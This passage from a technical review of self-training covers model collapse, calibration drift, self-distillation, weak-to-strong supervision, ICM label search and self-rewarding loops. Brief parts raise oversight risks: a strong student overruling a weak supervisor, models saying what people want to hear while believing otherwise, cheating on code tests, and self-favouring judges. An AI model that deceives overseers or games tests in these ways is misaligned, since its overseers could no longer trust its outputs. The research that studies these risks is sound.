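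Shumailov and colleagues also proved that if each round fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous fit, the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected distance grows because the mean wanders, not because the variance shrinks.

The 2024 paper's evidence on language models comes from OPT-125m, a small Meta model that the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of 64-token passages from those articles, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. The original fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Over the generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By generation nine, the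 model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

This loop, though, generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, rather than by exact sampling. Each successor then trained on that text for five epochs. Either choice would sharpen a model even without the loss of rare outcomes. Another run kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation and trained for ten epochs, and its performance declined only slightly.

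### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues centred their reply on that last result. They argue that new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it, so in a realistic chain of models, each model trains on the original data plus everything generated since.

They compared the two arrangements mathematically in linear regression. In each round, the current model labels the inputs, random noise is added to the labels, and the next model fits them. Let E₁ be the expected error of the first model, which trained on real data. If each round's labels replace the previous ones, then after n rounds

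error = E₁ × n

If the labels accumulate instead,

error = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times E₁ with replacement and 1.63 times E₁ with accumulation. Data from round i make up a fraction 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result from the average over runs to individual runs, showing that with probability one the error diverges under replacement and does not diverge under accumulation.

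Experiments with neural networks mostly gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from a model. They trained a fresh network in every round. When newly generated stories replaced the old ones, test loss rose from round to round, and it rose faster when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, loss stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with generated sets as large as the accumulated ones. Performance still declined, but more slowly.

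Image models did less well. On photographs of faces, error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. So accumulation can greatly limit the error without preventing some loss of variety.

### Where the bound on error holds

Generated data can still harm a model when its error is bounded. In the regression example, accumulating data leaves the final model up to 64 per cent worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point, citing earlier work in which accumulating too much synthetic data produced a worse model than real data alone.

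In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied whether the result extends beyond regression to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable and is the principle behind ordinary language-model training. Each round adds n samples from the latest model to all the earlier data. They prove that if the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and some other standard conditions hold, the model stays close to the truth even as the real share of the data approaches zero. For this to hold, n has to grow only slightly with the number of rounds.

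Without smoothness, the result can fail at once. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a family of distributions for which the first model, trained on n real samples between 0 and 1, is nearly perfect. It puts a probability of roughly 1/(4n) on values between 2 and 3, where there are no real data. When it generates n samples, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one falls there. The family also contains distributions with a spike between 2 and 3, but the spike is extremely narrow only when the rest of the distribution is far from the truth. Placing such a narrow spike on the stray sample raises its probability enough to outweigh the worse fit to the other data, so the next model does this. The second model's error then stays above a fixed level however large n is, even though all the real data are still in the training set. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and think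 neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions at least approximately.

Fresh real data can do more than limit the error. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, consider a developer who collects new data in every round but cannot tell which items are real. A fraction α of each new batch comes from the current model and the rest from the real world, and the developer fits a normal distribution to everything collected so far. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the following sum is infinite:

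Σ (real fraction of the new batch) × (the batch's share of all the data)

With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the round number. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so any constant real fraction is enough. A real fraction that falls as 1/log t also works, but one that falls as 1/√t falls too quickly.

However, convergence can be very slow. In round t, the existing error in the mean shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − (1 − α)/t, so when most of the data are generated, the squared error falls roughly as t^(−2(1 − α)). If 90 per cent of each batch is generated, the total number of rounds must grow 32-fold to halve the squared error. When less than half is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. Filtering out generated text could therefore help a lot even where theory rules out collapse.

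Some results seem to directly contradict this optimism. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when training mixes real and synthetic data. According to Barzilai and Shamir, that analysis covers a single round of training in which some labels come from a fixed, faulty source, so it does not describe a chain of models learning from an accumulating dataset. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that if a group of models train only on one another's output, an outside model that learns from one of them can collapse too, even if most of its own data are real.

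All of these defences need real data, which many self-training loops do not have. They also concern error, and we can learn little from them about whether a model's confidence still indicates how likely it is to be right.

### Confidence after five rounds

Sumit and colleagues measured confidence directly in the five-round loop described earlier. They ran the loop with three random seeds, using Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode turned off. In each round, the model gave short answers to trivia questions, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, and then trained on those answers for two epochs. After each round, the researchers tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training set, using the probability of the chosen option as its confidence.

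| Measure | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| Accuracy on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.711 | 0.704 |

Here the AUC measures how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Neither overall accuracy nor the AUC changed by more than chance would explain. But of the 120 answers the model was most confident in, about 96 were correct instead of 104. The average entropy of its next-token predictions on the answers it generated for training fell by 60 per cent, from 0.293 nats in the first set of answers to 0.117 in the fifth.

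The model was already extremely overconfident before training. Its average confidence was 0.963, which left little room to measure a further rise. The researchers therefore divided the starting model's logits by a temperature of about 10.5, so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, and applied the same correction after round five. The corrected average confidence was then 4.9 percentage points above accuracy.

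Of the three kinds of damage, the loop produced lower entropy and higher confidence but almost no loss of accuracy. The result covers one small model, short answers and a multiple-choice test. In longer runs with majority-vote rewards, however, accuracy usually rises at first and then falls.

An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also reports growing overconfidence under "self-improvement", but mostly in models that repeatedly criticised and revised their answers without training. Its two fine-tuned models learned from an outside dataset, and calibration improved for one of them. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effects of training a model on targets built from its own predictions.

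### Repeated fitting and truncated sampling

Training on exact samples from a model's own predictions does not push the model in any direction on average. Sumit and colleagues' loop departed from this ideal by using repeated fitting and truncated sampling, so they removed each separately and then both together.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard: two epochs, truncated sampling | 79.5 |
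| Two epochs, exact sampling (one seed) | 85.6 |
| Two epochs on half the answers | 88.1 |
| One epoch, truncated sampling | 94.4 |
| One epoch, exact sampling (one seed) | 100.3 |

Repeated fitting caused most of the sharpening. Some of the benefit of a single epoch comes from training less, since two epochs on half the answers take the same number of steps as one epoch on all of them and also kept more entropy than the standard loop. But a single epoch on all the answers kept even more.

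Repetition also makes this experiment more like the resampling example, where each new model matches the frequencies in its sample exactly and so loses any answer missing from the sample. One pass of gradient descent moves the model only slightly towards the sample, and training on the next question moves it in a different direction. The more often the loop repeats an answer, the closer the model comes to fitting the sample exactly, and the more sampling noise it learns.

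Truncation caused the rest, and its effect grows over time. Top-p sampling left only one possible token at 73 per cent of positions at the start and at 90 per cent after five rounds. As the model becomes sharper, the same truncation setting therefore produces sharper targets.

With one epoch and exact sampling, entropy was 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the fifth. The zero-gradient argument predicts this stability, though the run used a single seed. The model did not stay calibrated, however, and its confidence on the multiple-choice test ended 7.3 points below its accuracy. Steady entropy on a model's own short answers evidently does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence on a different kind of question.

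### Temperature and discrimination

A model's confidence can be too high overall, or it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and these problems need different fixes. Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly. The first has a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. It is much too confident, but a user could use its confidence to separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. The second always has a confidence of 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated on average, but a user could not tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

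Sumit and colleagues call the overall level of confidence "temperature" and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "discrimination". Dividing the logits by a single number can correct the overall level. Dividing by 2, for example, changes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.44, 0.31, 0.16, 0.08) and softens every other prediction as well. This generally can't repair discrimination, because the division doesn't depend on which answers are wrong.

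The researchers tried several remedies, each with three seeds. In the table, drift is average confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, measured from the corrected starting model.

| Remedy | Drift (percentage points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.9 | 0.704 |
| One epoch per round | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Skip tokens predicted with probability above 0.9 | −1.9 | 0.714 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.0 | 0.715 |
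| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 |
| Replace half the answers with reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 |

The first three remedies kept the overall level of confidence about right. They reduce the pressure towards certainty for right and wrong answers alike, and none raised the AUC by more than chance might explain. Focal loss and two samples per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident.

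The two-sample result suggests one reason. If a model gives one answer a high probability, it will usually produce that answer twice. Otherwise, it may produce two different answers and then train on both, which lowers its confidence most where it is already uncertain. Focal loss does something similar by multiplying each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability. With γ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.5 has 25 times the weight of one at 0.9. This moves training towards uncertain tokens, but it also greatly reduces how strongly training pushes the model to be confident on any token. The experiment used three seeds and could not rule out that focal loss helped partly because it amounts to less training.

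Adding real answers, the standard defence against collapse, caused the largest shift in confidence. It appeared to help the uncorrected model, because any drop in confidence brings a badly overconfident model closer to its accuracy. The same change left a calibrated model far too unsure. Keeping only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident had the opposite effect. In a test with one seed, it produced a drift of +4.6 points, compared with −0.3 for a random half.

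Training with focal loss and then adjusting the temperature repaired both properties. The new temperature was set so that the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the corrected starting model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence, fell from 14.7 to 9.4 points, about the same as in the standard loop. The AUC was 0.750. Setting the new temperature required no labels, although correcting the starting model had.

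### When the teacher already knows the answer

Self-distillation with extra context can change confidence for a different reason. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) points out that the teacher always has more evidence than the student will have when deployed. If the teacher's context includes the solution, its high confidence is justified, but a student that learns to express the same confidence won't have the evidence to support it.

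In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how self-distillation affects mathematical reasoning. They first gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, 100 problems that it usually got wrong. They varied what it could read before answering and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

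| Context | Score | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written after reading the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Responses became shorter and more confident as the context revealed more. Words expressing doubt also became about three times rarer per token, so the shorter length doesn't fully explain the drop in doubt.

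The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. Responses written without help barely changed its performance. On AIME 2024, for example, accuracy went from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, and on AIME 2025 from 37.9 to 40.0. Responses written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2 and 12.7 per cent, and on the easier MATH-500 from 92.2 to 65.5. These responses were also correct, but they were written in a way that works for a model that can see the solution, and the student had to write that way without seeing it.

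On-policy self-distillation had the same effect. Kim and colleagues applied Hübotter and colleagues' method to about 14,000 maths problems, with a frozen teacher. When the teacher read the full solution, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 40 per cent on AIME 2024 and 15 per cent on AMC 2023. When the teacher read the solution without the reasoning, accuracy fell less. Training with GRPO raised both scores slightly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, and it fell more with the model's reasoning mode on. With that mode off, the model's answers were much shorter to begin with, and accuracy fell only from 25 to 23 per cent.

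To test whether expressing less doubt lowered accuracy, the researchers penalized the ten words during GRPO training. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This supports the idea that expressions of doubt help the model solve problems, but the penalty also made responses shorter, so reduced reasoning may explain part of the drop. The study also counted words without measuring calibration, so it does not show whether the model's confidence became less accurate.

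Updating the teacher shortened responses further and lowered accuracy more than keeping it frozen, even when the teacher took on only 5 per cent of the student's weights at each update. A more confident student produces a more confident teacher, which then trains the student again. Hübotter and colleagues had found that slowly updated teachers did slightly better on programming problems, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

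The same method had improved scores in chemistry and programming, where it also cut words of doubt. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the test questions were. The chemistry study used the same six types of question in training and testing, and the programming study used the same 131 problems for both. A model that has practised a type of question many times has less need to stop and reconsider.

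They checked this by training Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. Accuracy on unseen problems dropped most with the smallest training sets, and even self-distillation on the full set left the model below its starting accuracy.

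### Damage from the target and damage from the loop

To separate the two sources of damage, we can imagine a loop with unlimited fresh samples, no truncation and a single pass over each sample. Any damage in that loop must come from the target.

Overconfidence and collapse are not built into self-training in the ideal case, where a model trains on a copy of its own distribution. The sharpening that Sumit and colleagues measured came from repetition and truncation, and the lost outcomes in the resampling example came from small samples. No real loop is ideal, but larger samples and single passes slow the loss of variety. Only outside data can restore an outcome that has disappeared.

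Hardened and majority-vote targets, by contrast, are meant to make the model more certain, and an ideal loop would do so sooner. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs with more votes per question collapsed earlier. Overconfidence is built into these targets wherever the favoured answer can be wrong. How much accuracy the model loses still depends on the loop, such as how long it runs and how the wrong labels on different questions combine.

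When the teacher reads the solution, its targets already express too little doubt, and a cleaner training loop would only copy that flaw more faithfully. Freezing the teacher stops the effect from compounding, but a frozen teacher still did harm in the maths experiments. Giving the teacher less of the solution reduced the harm because it changed the targets.

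## Can a model's own judgements replace labels people cannot give?

Most of the experiments so far used questions whose answers the researchers knew but kept out of training. On harder tasks, nobody knows the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People can still label such code as safe or unsafe, but many of their labels will be wrong, and a model trained on those labels may learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true.

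People can do worse than a model even on an ordinary task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. The five were right about 60 per cent of the time, while a Llama model that had seen gold labels was right about 80 per cent of the time. Human labels would limit the model's accuracy here, so overseers have a reason to try the model's own judgements.

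### Mixing given labels with the model's own predictions

The idea of letting a model dispute its labels comes from image recognition. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, trained a network by cross-entropy towards a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × given label + α × the network's own prediction

The soft version uses the predicted probabilities, and the hard version uses the most probable class as a pseudo-label. With a stop-gradient on the target, the soft version would only slow learning. Reed and colleagues leave out the stop-gradient, which adds α times the entropy of the network's predictions to the loss. Grandvalet and Bengio had earlier used a similar entropy term for unlabelled examples.

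The hard version worked better. It raised accuracy at recognising emotions in photographs of faces from 85.3 to 86.8 per cent, while the soft version reached 85.6. The gain was much larger for finding people in photographs where many people had no label, with average precision rising from 30.9 to 44.6 per cent. On handwritten digits, the best α for the hard version was only 0.2. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

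### Letting a strong model overrule a weak supervisor

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used the same loss with far more weight on the model's own view. As a stand-in for people supervising a more capable system, they trained a small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

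(student − supervisor) / (student trained on gold labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and a student trained on gold labels 80, the first student has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Plain training on the weak labels teaches the student the supervisor's errors along with the task. The researchers therefore added a confidence loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(weak label, prediction) + α × CE(hardened prediction, prediction)

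CE is the cross-entropy with the target as its first argument, so this is the hard version of the 2014 method. For yes-or-no questions, the hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half the examples count as "yes", which suited datasets with equal numbers of each answer. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students, so that the student learns the task before its own predictions can override the labels it was given.

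Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that some code is safe, the student gives 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident that the code is safe. With the weak label alone, the target would have been 0.3. If the code is safe, the combined target corrects the supervisor's mistake. But the target would also be 0.825 if the code contained a flaw that only the supervisor had detected, and training would then make the student more confident in a wrong answer.

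When the student and the supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Overruling the supervisor therefore improves accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of the disagreements, and nothing in the loss checks whether it is.

The gains varied greatly by task.

| Task | Gap recovered from weak labels alone | Most successful addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
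| 22 language datasets | about 25% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student | confidence loss | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the weakest supervisors | passing labels up through models of intermediate size | clear improvement, mostly for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10% | first training the student on the text of the replies | roughly 10 to 20 points more |

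On the language datasets, the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes when trained with the confidence loss, as intended. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with plain training. On predicting people's preferences, the task that matters most for oversight, students trained with the method still performed far below students trained on gold labels.

Later tests found smaller benefits. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. Students consistently beat their supervisors, but most changes to the training did not help, and only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent gain. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with GPT-2 models and α at 0.2. These students were much smaller than GPT-4, and Burns and colleagues had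 seen large gains only when the student was far stronger than its supervisor.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that complementary knowledge in the supervisor and student also plays a crucial part in these gains. If both models make the same mistakes, neither can do much to correct the other.

A supervisor may also want to teach something other than facts, such as a style. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) approximated the confidence loss for GPT-4o-mini by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the model itself. Accuracy improved, but the model learned less of the style that the teacher was meant to pass on, so a method that helps a student avoid its supervisor's errors can also keep it from learning what the supervisor wants to teach.

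### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues dropped the supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score of a set of labels is

U = λ × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and λ is a weight that usually starts at 50. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model can infer each label from the others. The second term enforces logical consistency through simple rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right.

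One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether writing correct code or cheating on its tests is more harmless. Suppose the labels favour honesty and correct code, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three. The sum of the log probabilities is then 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. Labels that favour lying and cheating also follow a rule, but it clashes with the model's understanding of "harmless". If each has a probability of 0.6, the sum is −2.04. Labels that favour honesty and cheating follow no obvious rule, and if each has a probability of 0.2, the sum is −6.44. ICM therefore ranks the first set highest.

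If every claim were marked true, the labels would also be easy to predict, but they would break the consistency rule in both pairs. When the researchers removed the consistency rules, the search on one dataset almost always ended with the same label for every example, much like the models that learned to answer every maths problem with 1.

Trying every possible set of labels is infeasible, so ICM improves one set step by step:

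1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

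Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately. The repair in the third step is necessary because, with λ at 50, a small gain in predictability can outweigh many contradictions.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

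| Source of the training labels | Maths solutions (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| One person per example | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

On the blog posts, ICM reached 79.7 per cent, almost the same as gold labels and well above the human annotators.

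ICM failed on a preference that the researchers made up. They built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance, because they follow the meaning of "better" that is most natural to the model, which has nothing to do with the sun.

Results for chatbots have become more modest. Anthropic's first announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained without human labels outperformed one trained with them. A later version of the paper used Claude 4 Sonnet instead, and the two assistants scored equally on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code.

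That version also compared reward models, which predict which of two replies is better. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels for Haiku but worse on average for Sonnet, the stronger model. This is discouraging for a method meant for very capable models, though people could still judge these replies well. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to work better than human labels once models surpass people on the task itself.

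### How much of the gain comes from coherence

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM mattered and found that much of the improvement required no search. Depending on the dataset, a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many gold-labelled examples. The examples apparently helped the model to recognise the task and the answer format, whatever their labels.

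A simple loop did almost as well as gold labels. The model labelled some examples, the researchers corrected contradictions, and the model used the corrected labels as examples for the next batch. This closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. The loop never computed the mutual predictability score, although reusing labels as examples may raise that score indirectly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their gold labels matched. If the model recognised one answer as clearly false, the rule could reveal the labels of the others. The leak doesn't affect the other datasets, but when the researchers ran the published code on Alpaca with the same settings as Wen and colleagues, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before the search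 finished.

The match with gold labels may also hold only for small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy rose by about ten points with gold labels but mostly did not improve with labels from their simpler methods. In some runs that kept updating the labels, accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. Freezing the labels prevented the fall, but the extra data still brought no gain. They did not test ICM itself at this size. The result fits the information argument, since only the gold labels add new information.

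### Coherent labels that are not true

Agreement among labels shows that they follow some rule the model knows, but that rule may not be truth. Suppose common opinion is right about 950 of 1,000 claims and wrong about the other 50. Labels that follow common opinion could be as consistent and predictable as labels that follow the truth. If the people who made the test shared the 50 mistakes, the common-opinion labels would score 100 per cent and the true labels only 95. Overseers most need the model's help on those 50 claims.

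*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust coherence. It treats coherence as regularization, a preference for behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and argues that the pretrained model is the best available guide because it has learned from the most data. But people wrote most of that data, so the model may favour mistakes they share.

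In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who was supervising tests of ICM similarly wrote that the method's value will depend on cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about their own experiments, because their student models had never practised imitating small models, whereas future models will have had a lot of practice predicting people.

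The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that a model can prefer truth to popular error, since the questions are about popular errors. However, people have already identified and corrected these errors in writing, and the leak makes the score hard to interpret.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They built datasets in which Llama models could easily detect a feature other than truth. They tested repeated self-labelling in the prompt, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, and several methods that read a true-or-false signal from the model's internal activations.

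When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than ten percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Given a mix of maths solutions and political opinions with no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths.

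Canavan and colleagues also tried to steer the methods towards truth by adding gold labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. This sometimes helped, but not reliably. They point out that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no gold labels to check against.

This problem does not arise when the goal is to predict what people think. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to surveys of people's values. With ICM labels, the model's answers were more stable than with gold labels, and its calibration was about as good. For other goals, Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

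### Training a model on its own grades

ICM produces labels before training starts, whereas *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has the model judge its own answers in each round of training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then grades them out of five. The grading instructions, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), add a point for each standard an answer meets, beginning with relevance. Training then uses pairs of these answers, raising the probability of the higher-graded answer relative to the lower-graded one. The updated model writes and grades the next set.

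After three rounds of training on its own judgements, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. It also became better at judging answers. But AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model as the judge, so the test could favour some of the same qualities in answers as the trained model does. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

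*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which an answer's grade is the log-probability that the current model gives it. Training fits the change in the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities to the difference in their grades. If the fit were exact, each round would square the probabilities and rescale them. This is the same as repeated sharpening at temperature 0.5, which ends in certainty. Real grades need not follow log-probability, so the danger in practice depends on how much higher a judge grades text that it would be likely to write itself.

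Models tend to prefer their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own text above text that people considered equally good. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better or worse, the preference grew or shrank in proportion.

Later work disputes how much of this preference is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may rightly prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites a finding by Roytburg and colleagues that about 90 per cent of measured self-preference reflects judges' uncertainty on hard questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) removes differences in quality between medical answers by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If the model that wrote an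 answer ranks it second and outside judges rank it third on average, the bias is one place. But *Great Models Think Alike* found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so outside judges may share the bias.

For self-rewarding, the cause of a model's preference for its own text matters more than its size. Both answers in a training pair come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for its own text would cancel out, but a bonus for familiar text would still favour the answers more typical of the model. *Self- and Other-Labels* describes research by Wataoka and colleagues that supports this second explanation, in which judges favour text they can easily predict. That would push the loop towards the sharpening in the simplified theory.

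There is little direct evidence on whether the bias grows from round to round. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested six families of models on tasks such as translation, and found that self-bias grew as models repeatedly judged and revised their own text. The text became more fluent without necessarily becoming a better translation. Larger models showed less bias, and feedback from outside the model reduced it significantly. Revising an answer does not change the model's parameters, so the bias could grow faster or slower when each round also trains the judge.

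## Do biases and unsafe behaviour grow when a model teaches itself?

A model that scores its own text may come to give higher scores to text like its own, and other faults could grow similarly. A classifier might become less accurate for one group while its average accuracy rises, and a chatbot that usually refuses dangerous requests might start to comply. The overall scores that developers watch may not reveal either change.

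### Which classes gain from pseudo-labels

*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) compared each class's accuracy before and after training on pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10 with 25 gold labels per class, the classifier's accuracy on cars started high and rose further, while its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half the classes, including dogs, had only 12 gold labels each, accuracy on dogs fell. Pseudo-labels are mostly correct for classes the classifier already recognises well, but it trains on many of its own mistakes for classes it recognises poorly.

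To compare groups, they define a benefit ratio. Like the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training, it measures how much of a gap closes, here the gap between accuracy with the few gold labels and accuracy with gold labels for all the data. A negative ratio means that pseudo-labels did harm. From upper bounds on the error, Zhu and colleagues derive the approximation

benefit ratio ≈ 1 − η/Δ

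where η is the share of wrong labels in the group's training data and Δ is the drop in error that the extra examples would bring if their labels were all correct. Suppose Δ is 20 percentage points. A group with 5 per cent wrong labels gets a ratio of 0.75, and a group with 25 per cent gets −0.25. Because the formula compares bounds instead of actual errors, it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

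Zhu and colleagues also tested a toxicity classifier on online comments that mentioned Asian, Black, Latin or white people. With 400 gold labels, the benefit ratios for toxic and non-toxic comments about each group ranged from −14 to +29 per cent, and three of the eight were negative. When the researchers balanced the data and used 800 gold labels, all eight were positive, between 4 and 25 per cent. Which ratios were negative also changed between settings. Non-toxic comments about white people had the highest ratio in the first test, but the only negative one when the researchers balanced the data and kept 400 labels. The benefits were clearly uneven, but there were too few labels to conclude that pseudo-labels consistently disadvantage a particular race.

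### When feedback amplifies a bias in the data

Pseudo-labels can also exaggerate a pattern already in the gold labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare, two thirds labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that hardens its predictions, always picking the most probable label, labels every woman "nurse". If people post those labels online and developers collect them for the next training set, the share of nurses rises. A classifier that samples labels from its predicted probabilities would keep labelling about two thirds of the women "nurse".

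In their model of the loop, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the current model to all the earlier data. Suppose a newly trained model's predictions are more biased than its training labels by at most δ. In the long run, let b be the extra bias in the training data. The model's predictions then have an extra bias of b + δ, and since these predictions make up k/(m + k) of the new data,

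b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k)

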